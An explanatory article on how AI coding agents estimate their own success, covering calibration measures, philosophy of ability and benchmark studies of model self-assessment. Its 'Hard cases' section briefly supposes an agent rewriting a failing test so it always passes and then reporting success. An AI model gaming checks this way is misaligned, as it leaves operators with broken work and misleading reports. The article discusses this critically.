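# How AI agents assess their own capabilities, and what operators need from general and task-specific self-assessment

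## Agents, operators and how a self-assessment is scored

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a language model, that carries out work in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, and chooses its next step based on the results. People who give an agent work can ask about its general abilities, meaning the kinds of work it can do and the things it can act on, or about how likely it is to succeed at a particular task. The agent's answers are self-assessments. Roboticists studied self-assessment before language models were good enough to act as agents, and for the same practical reason, which is that a machine that could predict its own failures would save its users much checking and some expensive mistakes.

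Suppose a company's payment system sometimes charges a customer twice because the bank's confirmation arrives late and the system sends the charge again. The head of the engineering team is considering giving the repair to a coding agent and first asks it two questions. When asked "What can you do?", the agent answers that it can read and edit code in several languages, trace faults, write tests and run them. This is a general self-assessment, and it would be the same if the fault were in the company's holiday calendar. When asked "Will you manage this?", the agent answers 80 percent. This is a task-specific self-assessment because it concerns only this repair. More exactly, it is a success estimate, meaning the agent's estimate of the probability that it will complete the task correctly.

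### The agent and its operator

A language model by itself only takes in text and produces text, so it needs ordinary software around it to open the payment system's code. This software sends the model the task and a description of the available tools. When the model's output contains a tool request, such as opening a file or running tests, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model's output indicates that the work is finished, or until the time or money runs out. Permissions limit what the tools can access. For example, the engineering team might let the agent edit and test a copy of the code but block access to the live payment database.

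"Agent" here means the whole assembly of model, software, tools and permissions, so changing any of these makes a different agent. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which agents attempted 100 repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of demanding software tasks, and other agents built on the same models estimated the chance of success. The estimating agents ran on a small program called mini-swe-agent and could search the code and read its version history, but could not change files or run anything. They therefore shared little more than a model with the agents they were assessing. An operator does much the same when they ask a chat model with no tools whether "you" could fix a payment fault, then give the job to a set-up with editing rights.

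Some roboticists define "agent" more narrowly. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) uses the word only for the algorithms, data and models beneath a machine, so the same agent can run a fleet of identical vehicles. The wider meaning, which includes permissions, suits coding agents better because withdrawing a permission can turn a likely success into a certain failure even if the model hasn't changed.

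The operator is the person or organisation that deploys an agent, sets its permissions and answers for its work. In the payment case, that is the engineering team. The nearest term in robotics is "problem holder", which *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) uses for the human who asked the robot to do the task and who uses its reports to make decisions and revise goals. The operator and the problem holder can be different. For example, the finance department may be the problem holder for the double charges but have no say over the agent's permissions.

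### Self-assessment and testing

A self-assessment is a report or signal from an agent about what it can do, and judging whether it is any good requires testing the agent as well. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked a model for the probability that it would succeed at each of 1,140 Python tasks. In a separate prompt, they gave it the task and checked the result. The probabilities are the self-assessment, and the checked results are the test used to score it.

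An agent's self-assessment can be useful even when the operator has benchmark scores. Those scores measure performance on other people's tasks, which have already been attempted and marked, but the operator has to decide about a task nobody has tried yet, such as the payment repair. The agent's success estimate is about that specific task, though only testing can show whether such estimates are informative.

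The estimate also has to cover the whole run. An agent can make a dozen sensible edits to the payment code and still leave the double charge in place, because the fault was in a file it never opened. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) accordingly treats an agent's confidence as a forecast that the whole run will reach its goal, not as confidence that the current step is correct. The goal also has to be defined. Norton and colleagues define proficiency by the probability and extent of success within a time limit, across a set of variations in the environment, and relative to a standard that depends on the context. An answer to "Will the repaired code pass these tests within an hour, including the cases where the bank replies late?" can be checked against the outcome, whereas "Will you manage this?" leaves the time limit, variations and standard unspecified.

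A self-assessment, in the broad sense, does not have to be in words. For example, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, predict an agent's eventual success from the numerical states inside its model as it works. The same measures apply to these predictions as to verbal self-assessments.

### Before, during and after the task

An operator can ask for an estimate of the chance of success before, during or after the work. Kaddour and colleagues open with a case similar to the payment repair, a fault in a service that handles logins. Before any work, the estimate was 72 percent, on the grounds that the issue was clear and the fix followed patterns already in the code. The estimate was 78 percent partway through and 92 percent for the finished patch. An agent told to look for bugs still gave 85 percent, but the patch failed. One case proves little, though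 it shows how the evidence behind an estimate changes. At first there is only the task and the code, then a partial attempt, and finally a complete solution.

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, so on a short task, a model asked for an estimate before it starts could work out the entire solution in its hidden reasoning and then report on that. To prevent this, Barkan and colleagues set the reasoning allowance to zero for these models in their short tasks. Kaddour and colleagues similarly barred the estimating agent from running code, because it might otherwise fixate on its own partial solution instead of judging how hard the task was.

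Kaddour and colleagues asked the agent for estimates during the work at 25, 50 and 75 percent of its steps, while Barkan and colleagues asked after every tool call in an experiment on longer tasks. These estimates matter most for long tasks, because an early estimate becomes less reliable as the work proceeds. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), an experiment with human participants, cautions that a report given in advance can quickly become outdated once tasks are longer or more complex.

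"After" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. In the coding studies, it means the probability that the finished patch is correct, which is already settled but not yet checked. In a demonstration reported in *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Krause and colleagues, 2020), a small humanoid robot gave 0.9 as the probability that it could dance, danced, and then gave 0.91667. The second figure is a forecast for the next dance, slightly higher because this one had gone well. An operator needs the probability that the patch is correct to decide whether to accept the payment repair, and the updated forecast to decide whether to send the agent more payment repairs.

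### Calibration and discrimination

A single outcome can't show that an agent was wrong to estimate an 80 percent chance of success, because an agent with that chance still fails one time in five. Scoring an agent's estimates therefore requires a set of tasks, each with an estimate p between 0 and 1 and an outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

*Overconfidence* is the average estimate minus the actual success rate. If the estimates average 0.8 and the agent succeeds at half the tasks, overconfidence is 0.3. A negative value means the agent underrates itself.

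*Calibration* is a stricter requirement. About 80 percent of the tasks to which the agent gave 0.8 should succeed, and likewise at every other level. An agent can have zero overconfidence and still be badly calibrated. For example, if it gives 0.9 to some tasks and 0.1 to equally many others, and half of each group succeed, its average estimate and its success rate are both 0.5, but its estimates are too high for the first group and too low for the second.

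The usual measure of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*, or ECE. To compute it, one sorts the tasks into bins by estimated probability of success, takes the absolute gap between the average estimate and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of tasks. An ECE of zero means that the average estimate equals the success rate in every bin. The choice of bins is conventional. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, use ten bins with equal numbers of predictions.

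*Discrimination* is the ability to tell tasks that will succeed from tasks that will fail, regardless of how high or low the estimates are overall. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a value of 1 means that every success ranked above every failure. Because only the order matters, halving all of an agent's estimates would leave its AUROC unchanged.

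The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², the squared difference between the estimate p and the outcome y. Lower is better, and an agent that always gives 0.5 scores 0.25. Both miscalibration and poor discrimination raise the score. If the true chance of success is q, the expected score q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² is lowest when p equals q, so an agent cannot expect to improve its score by reporting a number above or below its actual estimate.

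### Two agents and ten tasks

The measures can give conflicting results. In an invented example, agents A and B each attempt ten tasks and succeed on five. Agent A states a confidence of 0.8 on every task. Agent B states 0.9 on the five tasks where it succeeds and 0.7 on the five where it fails.

Both agents have an average confidence of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.5, so both have an overconfidence of 0.3. The AUROC compares their confidence across the 25 possible pairs of a success and a failure. Agent A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, while agent B gives the success higher confidence in every pair and scores 1. Agent A's Brier score is 0.34, the average of 0.04 for a success and 0.64 for a failure. Agent B's is 0.25, the average of 0.01 and 0.49.

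An operator who keeps a record of estimates and outcomes can use it to rescale new estimates, which means replacing each number with another according to a fixed rule. For agent B, reading 0.9 as 1 and 0.7 as 0 removes every error. Agent A gives 0.8 for every task, so a rule can only replace that with one other number. The best replacement is 0.5, which makes agent A perfectly calibrated but still doesn't help the operator predict which tasks will fail.

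| | A as given (always 0.8) | A rescaled (always 0.5) | B as given (0.9 or 0.7) | B rescaled (1 or 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| ECE, one bin for each distinct estimate | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Brier score | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

Before rescaling, agent B has the worse calibration error, although it is clearly the more useful agent. With ten bins of one task each, the order flips, and agent A gets 0.5 and agent B 0.4. An ECE computed from a handful of tasks depends almost as much on the bins as on the agent. Agent A after rescaling has the same Brier score as agent B before rescaling. All of agent B's 0.25 is miscalibration, which a rule can remove. Miscalibration accounts for only 0.09 of agent A's original 0.34, and the remaining 0.25 comes from not telling the tasks apart.

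An operator with ten repairs waiting could use Agent B's estimates, raw or rescaled, to pick out the five to hand over. Agent A's estimates would only help the operator decide whether to delegate all ten or none.

Real agents fall between these extremes, and some are close to agent A. In the experiment of Kaddour and colleagues, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex gave finished patches an average success estimate of 73 percent, but only 35 percent were correct. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from estimates to outcomes, cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. It could not improve the AUROC, which was 0.58, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.70. After rescaling, the estimates from that agent are about right on average but nearly useless for choosing which patches to inspect. Even with 100 tasks, the interval is too wide to show whether this agent discriminated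 better than chance.

Rescaling has long been used to correct the probabilities given by image classifiers and other neural networks. According to *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), temperature scaling, which has a single adjustable parameter, is the simplest method and often the most effective. It changes the stated probabilities but not the classifier's accuracy, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. Every such rule is limited because it comes from past tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained models on trivia questions to predict which questions they could answer, then tested the predictor on arithmetic, code and story completion. It still separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well, but its probabilities were poorly calibrated on these new tasks. A rule based on last year's website fixes may therefore be misleading for payment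 repairs, so it would help an operator to keep a separate record for each kind of work.

General self-assessments raise the same problem. An agent can answer "What can you do?" with a capability profile, which gives an estimated success rate for each kind of work. *LADDER* (Yin, Liang et al., 2026) scores such a profile as 1 minus the average absolute gap between the estimated and actual rates. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 percent of interface fixes and 50 percent of database repairs. A flat profile of 70 percent for both is off by 0.2 on each and scores 0.8. A profile of 70 and 30 percent gets the same score for the same reason, but it correctly shows that the agent is much more likely to fail at database repairs. *LADDER* therefore also reports the average bias and the error that remains after removing it. The flat profile has no bias and a remaining error of 0.2, while the uneven one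 has a bias of −0.2 and no remaining error.

In practice, a flat profile can score better than one estimated subject by subject. Yin and colleagues tried to reconstruct the profiles of 18 language models from simulated user feedback on exam questions in 20 subjects. For 14 of the models, using one overall average for every subject scored better than the four statistical methods that estimated each subject separately.

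### Where the question came from

The idea that machines should report their own competence comes from robotics. A US Department of Defense grant paid for SUCCESS, a project of four universities to build robots that can assess how well they will perform a task, or why they cannot complete it, as Aguirre describes in *Project Is Funded with $7.5M Grant from U.S. Department of Defense*. In 2019 DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme on "competency-aware" machine learning. Its example, in *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019), was a passenger choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. One reports 90 percent accuracy at telling people from objects in such conditions, over more than 1,000 runs; the other reports 99 percent over fewer than 100. The passenger needs to know both the accuracy and the number of runs, because the higher figure is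 based on much less experience. Frasca and colleagues designed their robot's dialogue to go from "Do you know how to dance?" to the probability of dancing successfully, which correspond to the operator's two questions.

The dancing robot stored a success probability with each action, and Israelsen and colleagues work mainly with planners that contain an explicit model of how actions lead to outcomes. A language model has neither, so researchers had to find out whether it could give a sensible probability at all. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether language models could estimate two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that an answer the model has already proposed is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it proposes an answer. The results were encouraging for P(True), and for P(IK) on the kinds of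 question used in training.

Both quantities concern a single answer. In 2026, Kaddour and colleagues extended P(IK) to P(IS), for "I succeed", which is the probability that an agent built on a particular model completes a particular task, given whatever information is available when someone asks. An agent can recall the capital of France, but stopping the double charge takes a series of searches, edits and test runs, and the estimate has to account for the chance that any of them goes wrong.

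## General ability, ability on a given task, and reach

An agent that can edit code in several languages may still fail at the payment repair for a reason unrelated to code, such as lacking a password. The question "Can you do this?" covers both skill and access without distinguishing them. Philosophers have spent decades separating the meanings of "can", partly because arguments about free will depend on whether a person could have acted otherwise. Their distinctions fit AI agents fairly well.

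### Ability and opportunity

The usual example is a tennis player. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) describes a trained player at the service line with a ball and racquet. She has the *specific ability* to serve because she has everything she needs. Another player with the same training, who is miles from a court and has no racquet, has the *general ability* to serve because she has learned how and has often done it, but she can't serve now.

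"Can" sometimes also refers only to opportunity. Kittle (2022), in *On General and Non-General Abilities*, gives the example of being able to apply for a British passport, which is true of a British citizen even if they couldn't fill in the form. Likewise, "the agent can write to the payment database" may mean only that its password works.

Kittle mainly argues that "general" has two senses, which other philosophers sometimes confuse. An ability can be general because a person can have it without the opportunity to use it, like the player with no racquet. It can also be general because it brings success in a wide range of circumstances. He separates the two senses by imagining four people who can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, but only while listening to music. Marvin needs one particular song, Mary needs heavy metal, Marty needs classical music, and Margot can use any music. In a silent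 room, all four keep the ability but have no opportunity to use it, and Margot's ability still covers far more circumstances than Marvin's. Kittle concludes that "can memorise a pack of cards" identifies a useful ability only once someone specifies the circumstances in which success counts.

The two senses vary independently, so there are four kinds of claim an operator might hear about a coding agent:

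| | Whatever its present access | With its present access |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range | It can repair most faults in business software. | It can repair most faults in this company's systems. |
| Narrow range | It can repair double-charge faults in small Python programs. | It can repair the double charge in this payment system. |

Kittle uses "specific" for abilities that cover few circumstances and "particular" for abilities that come with the opportunity to use them. Most other writers call the second kind "specific". Below, "general" and "specific" have the meanings from the tennis example, and "wide" and "narrow" describe the range of circumstances an ability covers.

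A narrow ability can be useful without the wide one. Kittle describes a nervous learner, Dan, who can drive only on wide, straight roads in good weather with no traffic. That is enough for a friend who needs boxes moved along such a road on a quiet Sunday. A wide ability also doesn't guarantee success in a particular setting. Kittle gives the example of a good singer who freezes in front of her aunt. Similarly, an agent that repairs most Python programs may fail on one with an unusual structure.

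### Ability as a rate of success

According to an old theory, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. The Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of a good golfer who misses an easy putt. She presumably had the ability to hole it, even though she tried and failed.

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) replaces the single "would" with a proportion. A person has an ability if they succeed in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to do the thing. A darts player can hit the bull's eye if she hits it in enough of the situations in which she means to. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the player's track record, which covers only throws she has actually made. The track record is evidence about the rate, which determines whether she has the ability.

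General and specific abilities differ in which situations are relevant to judging them. Jaster gives the example of Fred, who has often done handstands but now has a broken arm. He has the general ability because he succeeds in enough situations where his muscles and sense of balance stay the same but the state of his arm varies. He lacks the specific ability because he fails when the broken arm is held fixed too. For an agent, the corresponding choice is whether to hold its present permissions fixed or let them vary.

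What counts as "enough" depends on the context. As Kittle notes, people expect near-certain success from someone who can walk, but not from someone who can score a penalty. He thinks a harder problem is that there are infinitely many possible situations, so it isn't clear what a proportion of them means. Operators can mostly avoid this by defining a population of tasks, such as the payment faults of the past year, and estimating the success rate from a sample.

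Jaster also gives more weight to situations where performance is better. Sometimes the average quality matters and sometimes the worst case does, as with an emergency doctor. Scoring each repair as 1 or 0 leaves out how good or bad it was. Two agents that each fix half of the payment faults would get the same score, even if one leaves the rest unchanged and the other makes them worse.

Storrs-Fox (2023), in *Graded Abilities and Action Fragility*, objects that Jaster counts too few failures. In his example, Emma always succeeds in taking a red sugar ball from a bowl if she tries, but sometimes her attention lapses and she never tries. Jaster's formula counts only situations in which Emma intends to take one, so her success rate is perfect. Storrs-Fox argues that her ability is still slightly unreliable, because the lapses can stop her from taking the ball. He proposes asking how easily a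 success could have been an unintended failure, including one in which the person never tried. He excludes deliberate failures because a golfer who misses on purpose to console her opponent is no worse at golf.

This objection matters for agents because an agent can open the payment code, notice an unrelated fault, fix that and stop. Suppose an operator assigns the payment repair 100 times. The agent succeeds in 60 runs, tries and fails in 20, drifts to other work in 10 and declines in 10. Its success rate is 75 percent (60 of 80) for the runs in which it tried, 67 percent (60 of 90) if the runs in which it drifted are included, and 60 percent for all 100 runs. The 67 percent figure is arguably the best measure of ability, but an operator who wants to know whether the double charges will stop needs the 60 percent figure, because a repair the agent declined is still not done. A success estimate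 should therefore cover every run in which the operator assigns the task, which also avoids having to decide whether a program has intentions.

### Competence, reach and the task at hand

These distinctions suggest treating an agent's abilities in three layers:

- *Competence* is what the model can do when it has suitable tools. It corresponds to the tennis player's training.
- *Reach* is what the agent can act on in its present set-up, given its tools, permissions, network access, time and budget. It corresponds to her racquet and court.
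- *Success on the task* is whether the agent will complete this piece of work correctly now. It corresponds to whether this serve goes in.

An agent's reach covers whatever would work if the agent tried it, which may be more than the operator meant to allow. It also includes anything the agent can obtain with what it already has. If a testing tool is missing but the agent can install software, the tool is within its reach.

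Neither competence nor reach determines the other. The surrounding software controls which folders a model can open, however competent the model is, and a simple script may have full access to the payment database but no capacity to repair anything. The two also change at different speeds. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* contrasts abilities, which tend to be stable features that people can rely on in many situations, with the opportunities that the world presents. The engineering team can withdraw a permission in a minute, while the model's competence stays the same until someone retrains or replaces the model.

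Competence is hard to isolate because a tester can observe it only through a particular set-up. A model that does badly when it can only read files might do well when it can also run tests, so a low benchmark score may come from a poor set-up rather than a weak model. A claim such as "this model can repair database faults" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the tools and time the model would have.

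An agent can have both competence and reach and still fail. Storrs-Fox discusses a case from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who misses a very short putt and insists that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. Some philosophers reply that Austin had only a general ability to hole such putts. Jaster allows for a strict sense of "can" in which this reply is correct. If we hold every fact of the situation fixed and assume that those facts determine what happens, only the actual situation remains, so the success rate is 0 or 1.

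Austin's position is easier to accept when applied to agents, because language models usually generate their output partly at random. An agent can succeed at the payment repair on one run and fail on the next with the same code and permissions. So a success estimate of 80 percent can be accurate even when the operator has fully specified the task and the set-up. In practice, the estimate also reflects uncertainty about how hard the task is.

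A success doesn't necessarily show competence. The Encyclopedia cites Anthony Kenny's example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull once in a lifetime and can't do it again. An agent that correctly changes a record in the payment database certainly had access at that moment, but it may have got the change right by luck.

### Ability and difficulty

A formula from educational testing links general ability to the chance of success on one task. The *Rasch model* gives each test-taker an ability *a* and each question a difficulty *b*, on the same scale, and sets

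probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(*b* − *a*)).

When ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 0.5. An agent with ability *a* = 1 has a 0.73 chance of succeeding on a task with difficulty *b* = 0 but only a 0.12 chance on a task with *b* = 3. Even if it knew its ability exactly, it couldn't tell whether it would probably succeed without knowing how hard the task was.

If the agent knew only that half of its tasks had *b* = 0 and half had *b* = 3, its best estimate for every task would be the average, 0.43. Those estimates would be right overall but useless for choosing tasks, like agent A's in the ten-task example. Test designers estimate *b* from how others performed on the same question. Nobody has attempted the payment repair, so someone has to judge its difficulty from the fault report and the code.

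Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment*, applied the Rasch model to language models. They gave 100 medical exam questions to 20 models, each under five styles of prompt, and treated the 100 combinations of model and prompt as separate test-takers. They then showed each model a question and the model's earlier answer, asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, and compared this with the error probability from the Rasch model. The most able models weren't consistently good at estimating this probability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded, had the highest abilities, 1.68 and 1.45, and their self-assessment errors were 1.06 and 4.13 (lower is better).

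Telling the models how hard each question was reduced their error significantly, with Gemini's falling to 1.59, while their ability hardly changed. Asking for structured reflection without the difficulty figure brought no significant improvement. This fits the formula, but the test made it easy to improve, because the researchers computed both the difficulty figure and the scoring standard from the same set of answers. A model could improve its score just by repeating roughly the number it had been given. Without help, none of the seven most able models did as well on this measure as always answering 50 percent, which would score 0.69 (with natural logarithms).

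A single ability number is limited because, under the Rasch model, an agent that is more likely than another to succeed at one task must be more likely to succeed at every task. Mary and Marty break this rule, since she does better with heavy metal and he does better with classical music. Coding agents can break it too. Suppose one agent has an ability of 2 on interface fixes and 0 on database repairs, while another has 1 on both. On tasks of difficulty 1, the uneven agent succeeds at 73 percent of interface fixes and 27 percent of database repairs, and the even agent succeeds at half of each. They have the same average success rate over equal numbers of both kinds, but an operator with a database to repair should choose the even agent.

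In Chen and colleagues' data, 90 of the 100 questions fit the Rasch model within the accepted range, and the other ten were only slightly outside it. One number may therefore be enough within a single subject and format. A software team's work varies much more than a medical exam, so a capability profile is more useful to an operator there. Even a good profile leaves out reach. The Rasch probability of success is above zero for even the hardest task, but an agent without access to the payment database has no chance of changing it.

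### Hard cases

The three layers are most useful when a plain yes or no would mislead. Suppose that the payment repair needs a change to the database. The agent has the competence to write the change but lacks reach because it has no access to any copy of the database, so its success estimate for the task as it stands is zero. "Yes" would be true only of the agent's general ability, and "no" would hide how little the operator has to do to change the answer. A truthful answer would be "Not with my present access, but probably if you give me a test copy of the database."

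An agent can also have reach that neither it nor the engineering team knows about. Suppose an old settings file contains a working password for the live database, the team has forgotten about it, and the agent hasn't opened the file. Live payment records are then within the agent's reach. If the agent said "No, I can't change live records," its answer would be sincere but false. It could truthfully say "I know of no way to change them, but I haven't searched the files for passwords."

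Jaster describes a similar case. Klaus can play the chord C minor, but he knows it only as "the cool chord" and thinks that "C minor" means D minor. He plays the wrong chord when asked for C minor, yet there is a good sense in which he can play it. An operator who is planning work mainly needs to know what the agent can do on request. An operator worried about damage to live records also has to consider what the agent might do unasked, because it could come across the password while following up some other fault. No self-assessment can rule that out, so the operator has to inspect the set-up.

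If an agent has succeeded once in five tries, the success may have been luck, and people dispute whether a lucky success shows ability. Mandelkern points out that it is natural to think both that ability requires control and that doing something shows that one is able to do it, but these ideas conflict when the success is a fluke. An operator can leave the meaning of "able" unsettled and ask for the success rate. After one success in five, the standard 95 percent interval for the true rate runs from about 0.5 to 72 percent, so more runs of the same task would help. For now, the agent can truthfully answer, "I have done it once in five tries, so I would put the next try at roughly 20 percent, with a lot of uncertainty."

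The answer changes if the agent may keep trying. Kittle describes a person who needs two or three tries to change a tyre but always succeeds, and is therefore reliable without being skilled. An agent with a true success rate of 20 percent has a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Repeated tries help only if the operator can tell which one worked and undo the others. Five attempts may be acceptable on a test copy of the payment system but are not on live customer accounts.

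An agent told to make the tests pass might also cheat by rewriting the test for double charges so that it always passes. Kittle grants that a mediocre tennis player may have the ability to beat a champion who is anaesthetised, hobbled and seriously ill. That ability is genuine, but it isn't the ability to beat the champion. Similarly, the agent's ability to pass a check it can rewrite is no evidence that it can repair the payment system. A truthful answer afterwards would be "The tests pass, but I changed one of them, and the double charge may still be there."

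An honest advance estimate should exclude any success of this kind. If the agent has an 80 percent chance of passing, 50 percent by a real repair and 30 percent by altering the test, it should estimate its chance of success at 50 percent. An operator who scores estimates against the altered test would wrongly conclude that 80 percent was accurate, and an ability number fitted to the same results would also be too high.

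In the last case, the agent has an hour and the repair would probably take it four. Time is part of reach, so the agent probably can't complete the repair in its present set-up, just as it couldn't without the password. A truthful answer has to include the time limit, for example "about 20 percent within the hour, and 70 percent if I have until this evening," so that the operator can decide whether the repair is worth the wait. "Yes, eventually" is a poor answer because almost anything is possible with no time limit. Even a program that made random edits and ran a reliable set of tests after each one would eventually find the repair.

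## What agents can say about their general abilities

Suppose the engineering team wants a capability profile of its coding agent, with separate success rates for interface fixes, database repairs and other kinds of work. The easiest method is to give the agent only a list of the kinds of work and ask it to estimate its success rate for each. The agent can then draw only on what the model learned in training. The team could instead show the agent a history of its past jobs, with colleagues' comments, and ask it to estimate the rates from that. But colleagues often say nothing, and sometimes they thank the agent for a repair that turns out not to work. A history in which someone has checked the outcome of every job is therefore better evidence. The team can also calculate the success rates itself and give them to the agent to repeat when asked.

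If the team supplies the rates, the team has already done the assessment and the agent only repeats it. The other methods are worth using only if they save some of that work without losing much accuracy.

### The LADDER study

Yin and colleagues compared all four methods in LADDER, a benchmark published in October 2026. They gave 18 language models four-option multiple-choice questions in 20 school and university subjects, from high-school biology to formal logic. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions. Each model went through 50 sessions of 50 questions, and a language model playing the user replied to every answer in a sentence or two.

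Each simulated user was an expert in three subjects. In those subjects, it was instructed to confirm right answers and correct wrong ones. In the other 17, it was to accept right answers and either accept wrong ones or sound unsure. In one session, a model gave a wrong figure for how many Americans value a free press, and the user thanked it and called the figure reassuring. In many other replies, the user only asked for more detail. A simple program that looked for explicit approval or rejection found it after only 5 to 16 percent of a model's answers.

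For each profile, Yin and colleagues report its fidelity (1 minus the average absolute gap between estimated and measured rates), its bias, and its shape error, which is the error left after removing the bias:

shape error = average of |(estimate − average estimate) − (measured rate − average measured rate)|

In the earlier example, the agent succeeds on 0.9 of interface fixes and 0.5 of database repairs. The profiles (0.7, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3) have the same fidelity, but only the second has a shape error of zero. If the team learned from a few checked jobs that the agent succeeds 70 percent of the time overall, it could add 0.2 to both estimates in the second profile and match the agent's actual success rates. Adding the same amount to both estimates in the first profile can't improve it, because its average is already right.

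### Asking cold

For the cold profiles, Yin and colleagues told each model that it had no history or outcomes to go on and asked for its expected accuracy in each subject. For 14 of the 18 models, the cold profile had higher fidelity than a constant profile that gave 0.5 for every subject. The table shows seven of the models, including the extremes.

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Fidelity, constant 0.5 | Fidelity, asked cold | Bias, asked cold | Fidelity, history with user feedback |
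|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 95.8% | 0.542 | 0.904 | −0.034 | 0.568 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | 0.570 | 0.858 | −0.059 | 0.844 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.8% | 0.642 | 0.797 | +0.008 | 0.762 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | 0.582 | 0.742 | −0.225 | 0.706 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 90.7% | 0.589 | 0.719 | −0.233 | 0.821 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.6% | 0.740 | 0.670 | +0.251 | 0.732 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | 0.562 | 0.316 | −0.682 | 0.414 |

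Beating a constant estimate of 0.5 is not hard for a strong model. If GPT-5.5 had claimed 100 percent in every subject, its average error would have been about 0.07 and its fidelity about 0.93, well above its actual 0.858. Unlike the Brier score, fidelity also penalises honest estimates in short sessions, where a subject may come up only two or three times. If a model's long-run success rate in a subject is 0.9 and a session has two questions on it, an estimate of 0.9 would be off by 0.16 on average, while an estimate of 1 would be off by only 0.10.

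The bias figures are more surprising because several strong models underrated themselves, whereas studies of single hard tasks usually find overconfidence. Claude Opus 4.7's average estimate was about 68 percent, and it got 90 percent right. But the researchers could score only 1,167 of its 2,500 attempts, and the 90 percent covers only those. An operator would probably count the unusable answers as failures, which would lower the model's success rate to 42 percent and make its estimate too high.

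DeepSeek-V4-Pro's large underestimate may come from the wording of the question. The model may have interpreted the remark about having no history as an instruction to assume it had no knowledge. Its estimates averaged about 0.25, the success rate of random guessing with four options, and its shape error over all sessions combined was the same as that of a flat profile. When Yin and colleagues asked the same model about ten subjects in MMLU-Pro, a different set of exam questions, it estimated 0.86 on average and scored 0.86.

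GPT-5.4's cold estimates averaged about 0.84 on both sets of questions. That was nearly right for the first set, but the model scored only 0.60 on MMLU-Pro. "How good are you at physics?" has no single correct answer, because the success rate depends on how hard the questions are. An operator asking about database repairs should specify the kind of repair and system, and perhaps include two or three typical fault reports.

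An operator usually has some idea of an agent's overall success rate, but a profile can also show where the agent is weaker. Most of the cold profiles did this badly. Shape error is the error that remains after an operator shifts a profile to the right average. A flat profile with the right average also has a shape error, because success rates differ between subjects. Over all sessions combined, the cold profile had a smaller shape error than the flat profile for five of the 18 models and a larger one for twelve, with one tie. For GPT-5.5, the shape error was 0.042 for the cold profile and 0.051 for the flat one. For Claude Opus 4.7, it was 0.075 for the cold profile and 0.059 for the flat one. So for most of these models, an operator who knew the overall rate would have done better to apply it to every subject than to use the corrected cold profile.

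A profile could rank the subjects correctly and still lose this comparison by exaggerating the differences between them. Correlation doesn't penalise exaggeration, but it gives a similar result. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked 12 models how they would behave in nine kinds of test, one of which measured accuracy by subject. Across subjects, a model's measured accuracy had a correlation of 0.06 with the accuracy it stated and 0.83 with the average measured accuracy of the other models. The models' strong and weak subjects were therefore largely the same, and an operator could have predicted them better from other models' published test results than from a model's own answers.

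When Blandfort and Pawar asked models which of two situations would have the higher rate, the correlation for accuracy by subject rose to 0.29. Showing a model the exact questions and asking for its success rate on them raised the correlation to 0.43, but that is no longer a question about general ability. An operator who asks without showing the agent specific tasks may therefore learn more from "Are you better at interface fixes or database repairs?" than from asking for a success rate on each.

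### Learning from a history

At the end of each session, Yin and colleagues showed the model a summary that gave the subject, the start of each question and the start of the user's reply, then asked what fraction of its answers had been correct in each subject. Fidelity was lower for 15 of the 18 models than when they were asked without the summary. GLM-5 fell from 0.904 to 0.568, barely better than the constant profile. The three that improved were Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose estimates without the summary had all been far off.

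The history could mislead because some feedback was wrong and most of it contained no verdict. To separate the two problems, Yin and colleagues replaced the models' own estimates with profiles from a program that counted explicit approvals and rejections across all of a model's sessions. These profiles had an average fidelity of 0.852. Correcting every wrong verdict raised this to 0.886, and adding correct verdicts for all the other answers necessarily raised it to 1. Missing feedback therefore lowered fidelity more than wrong feedback did. A team that wants to use its agent's history could start by having someone record whether the repair worked on each job.

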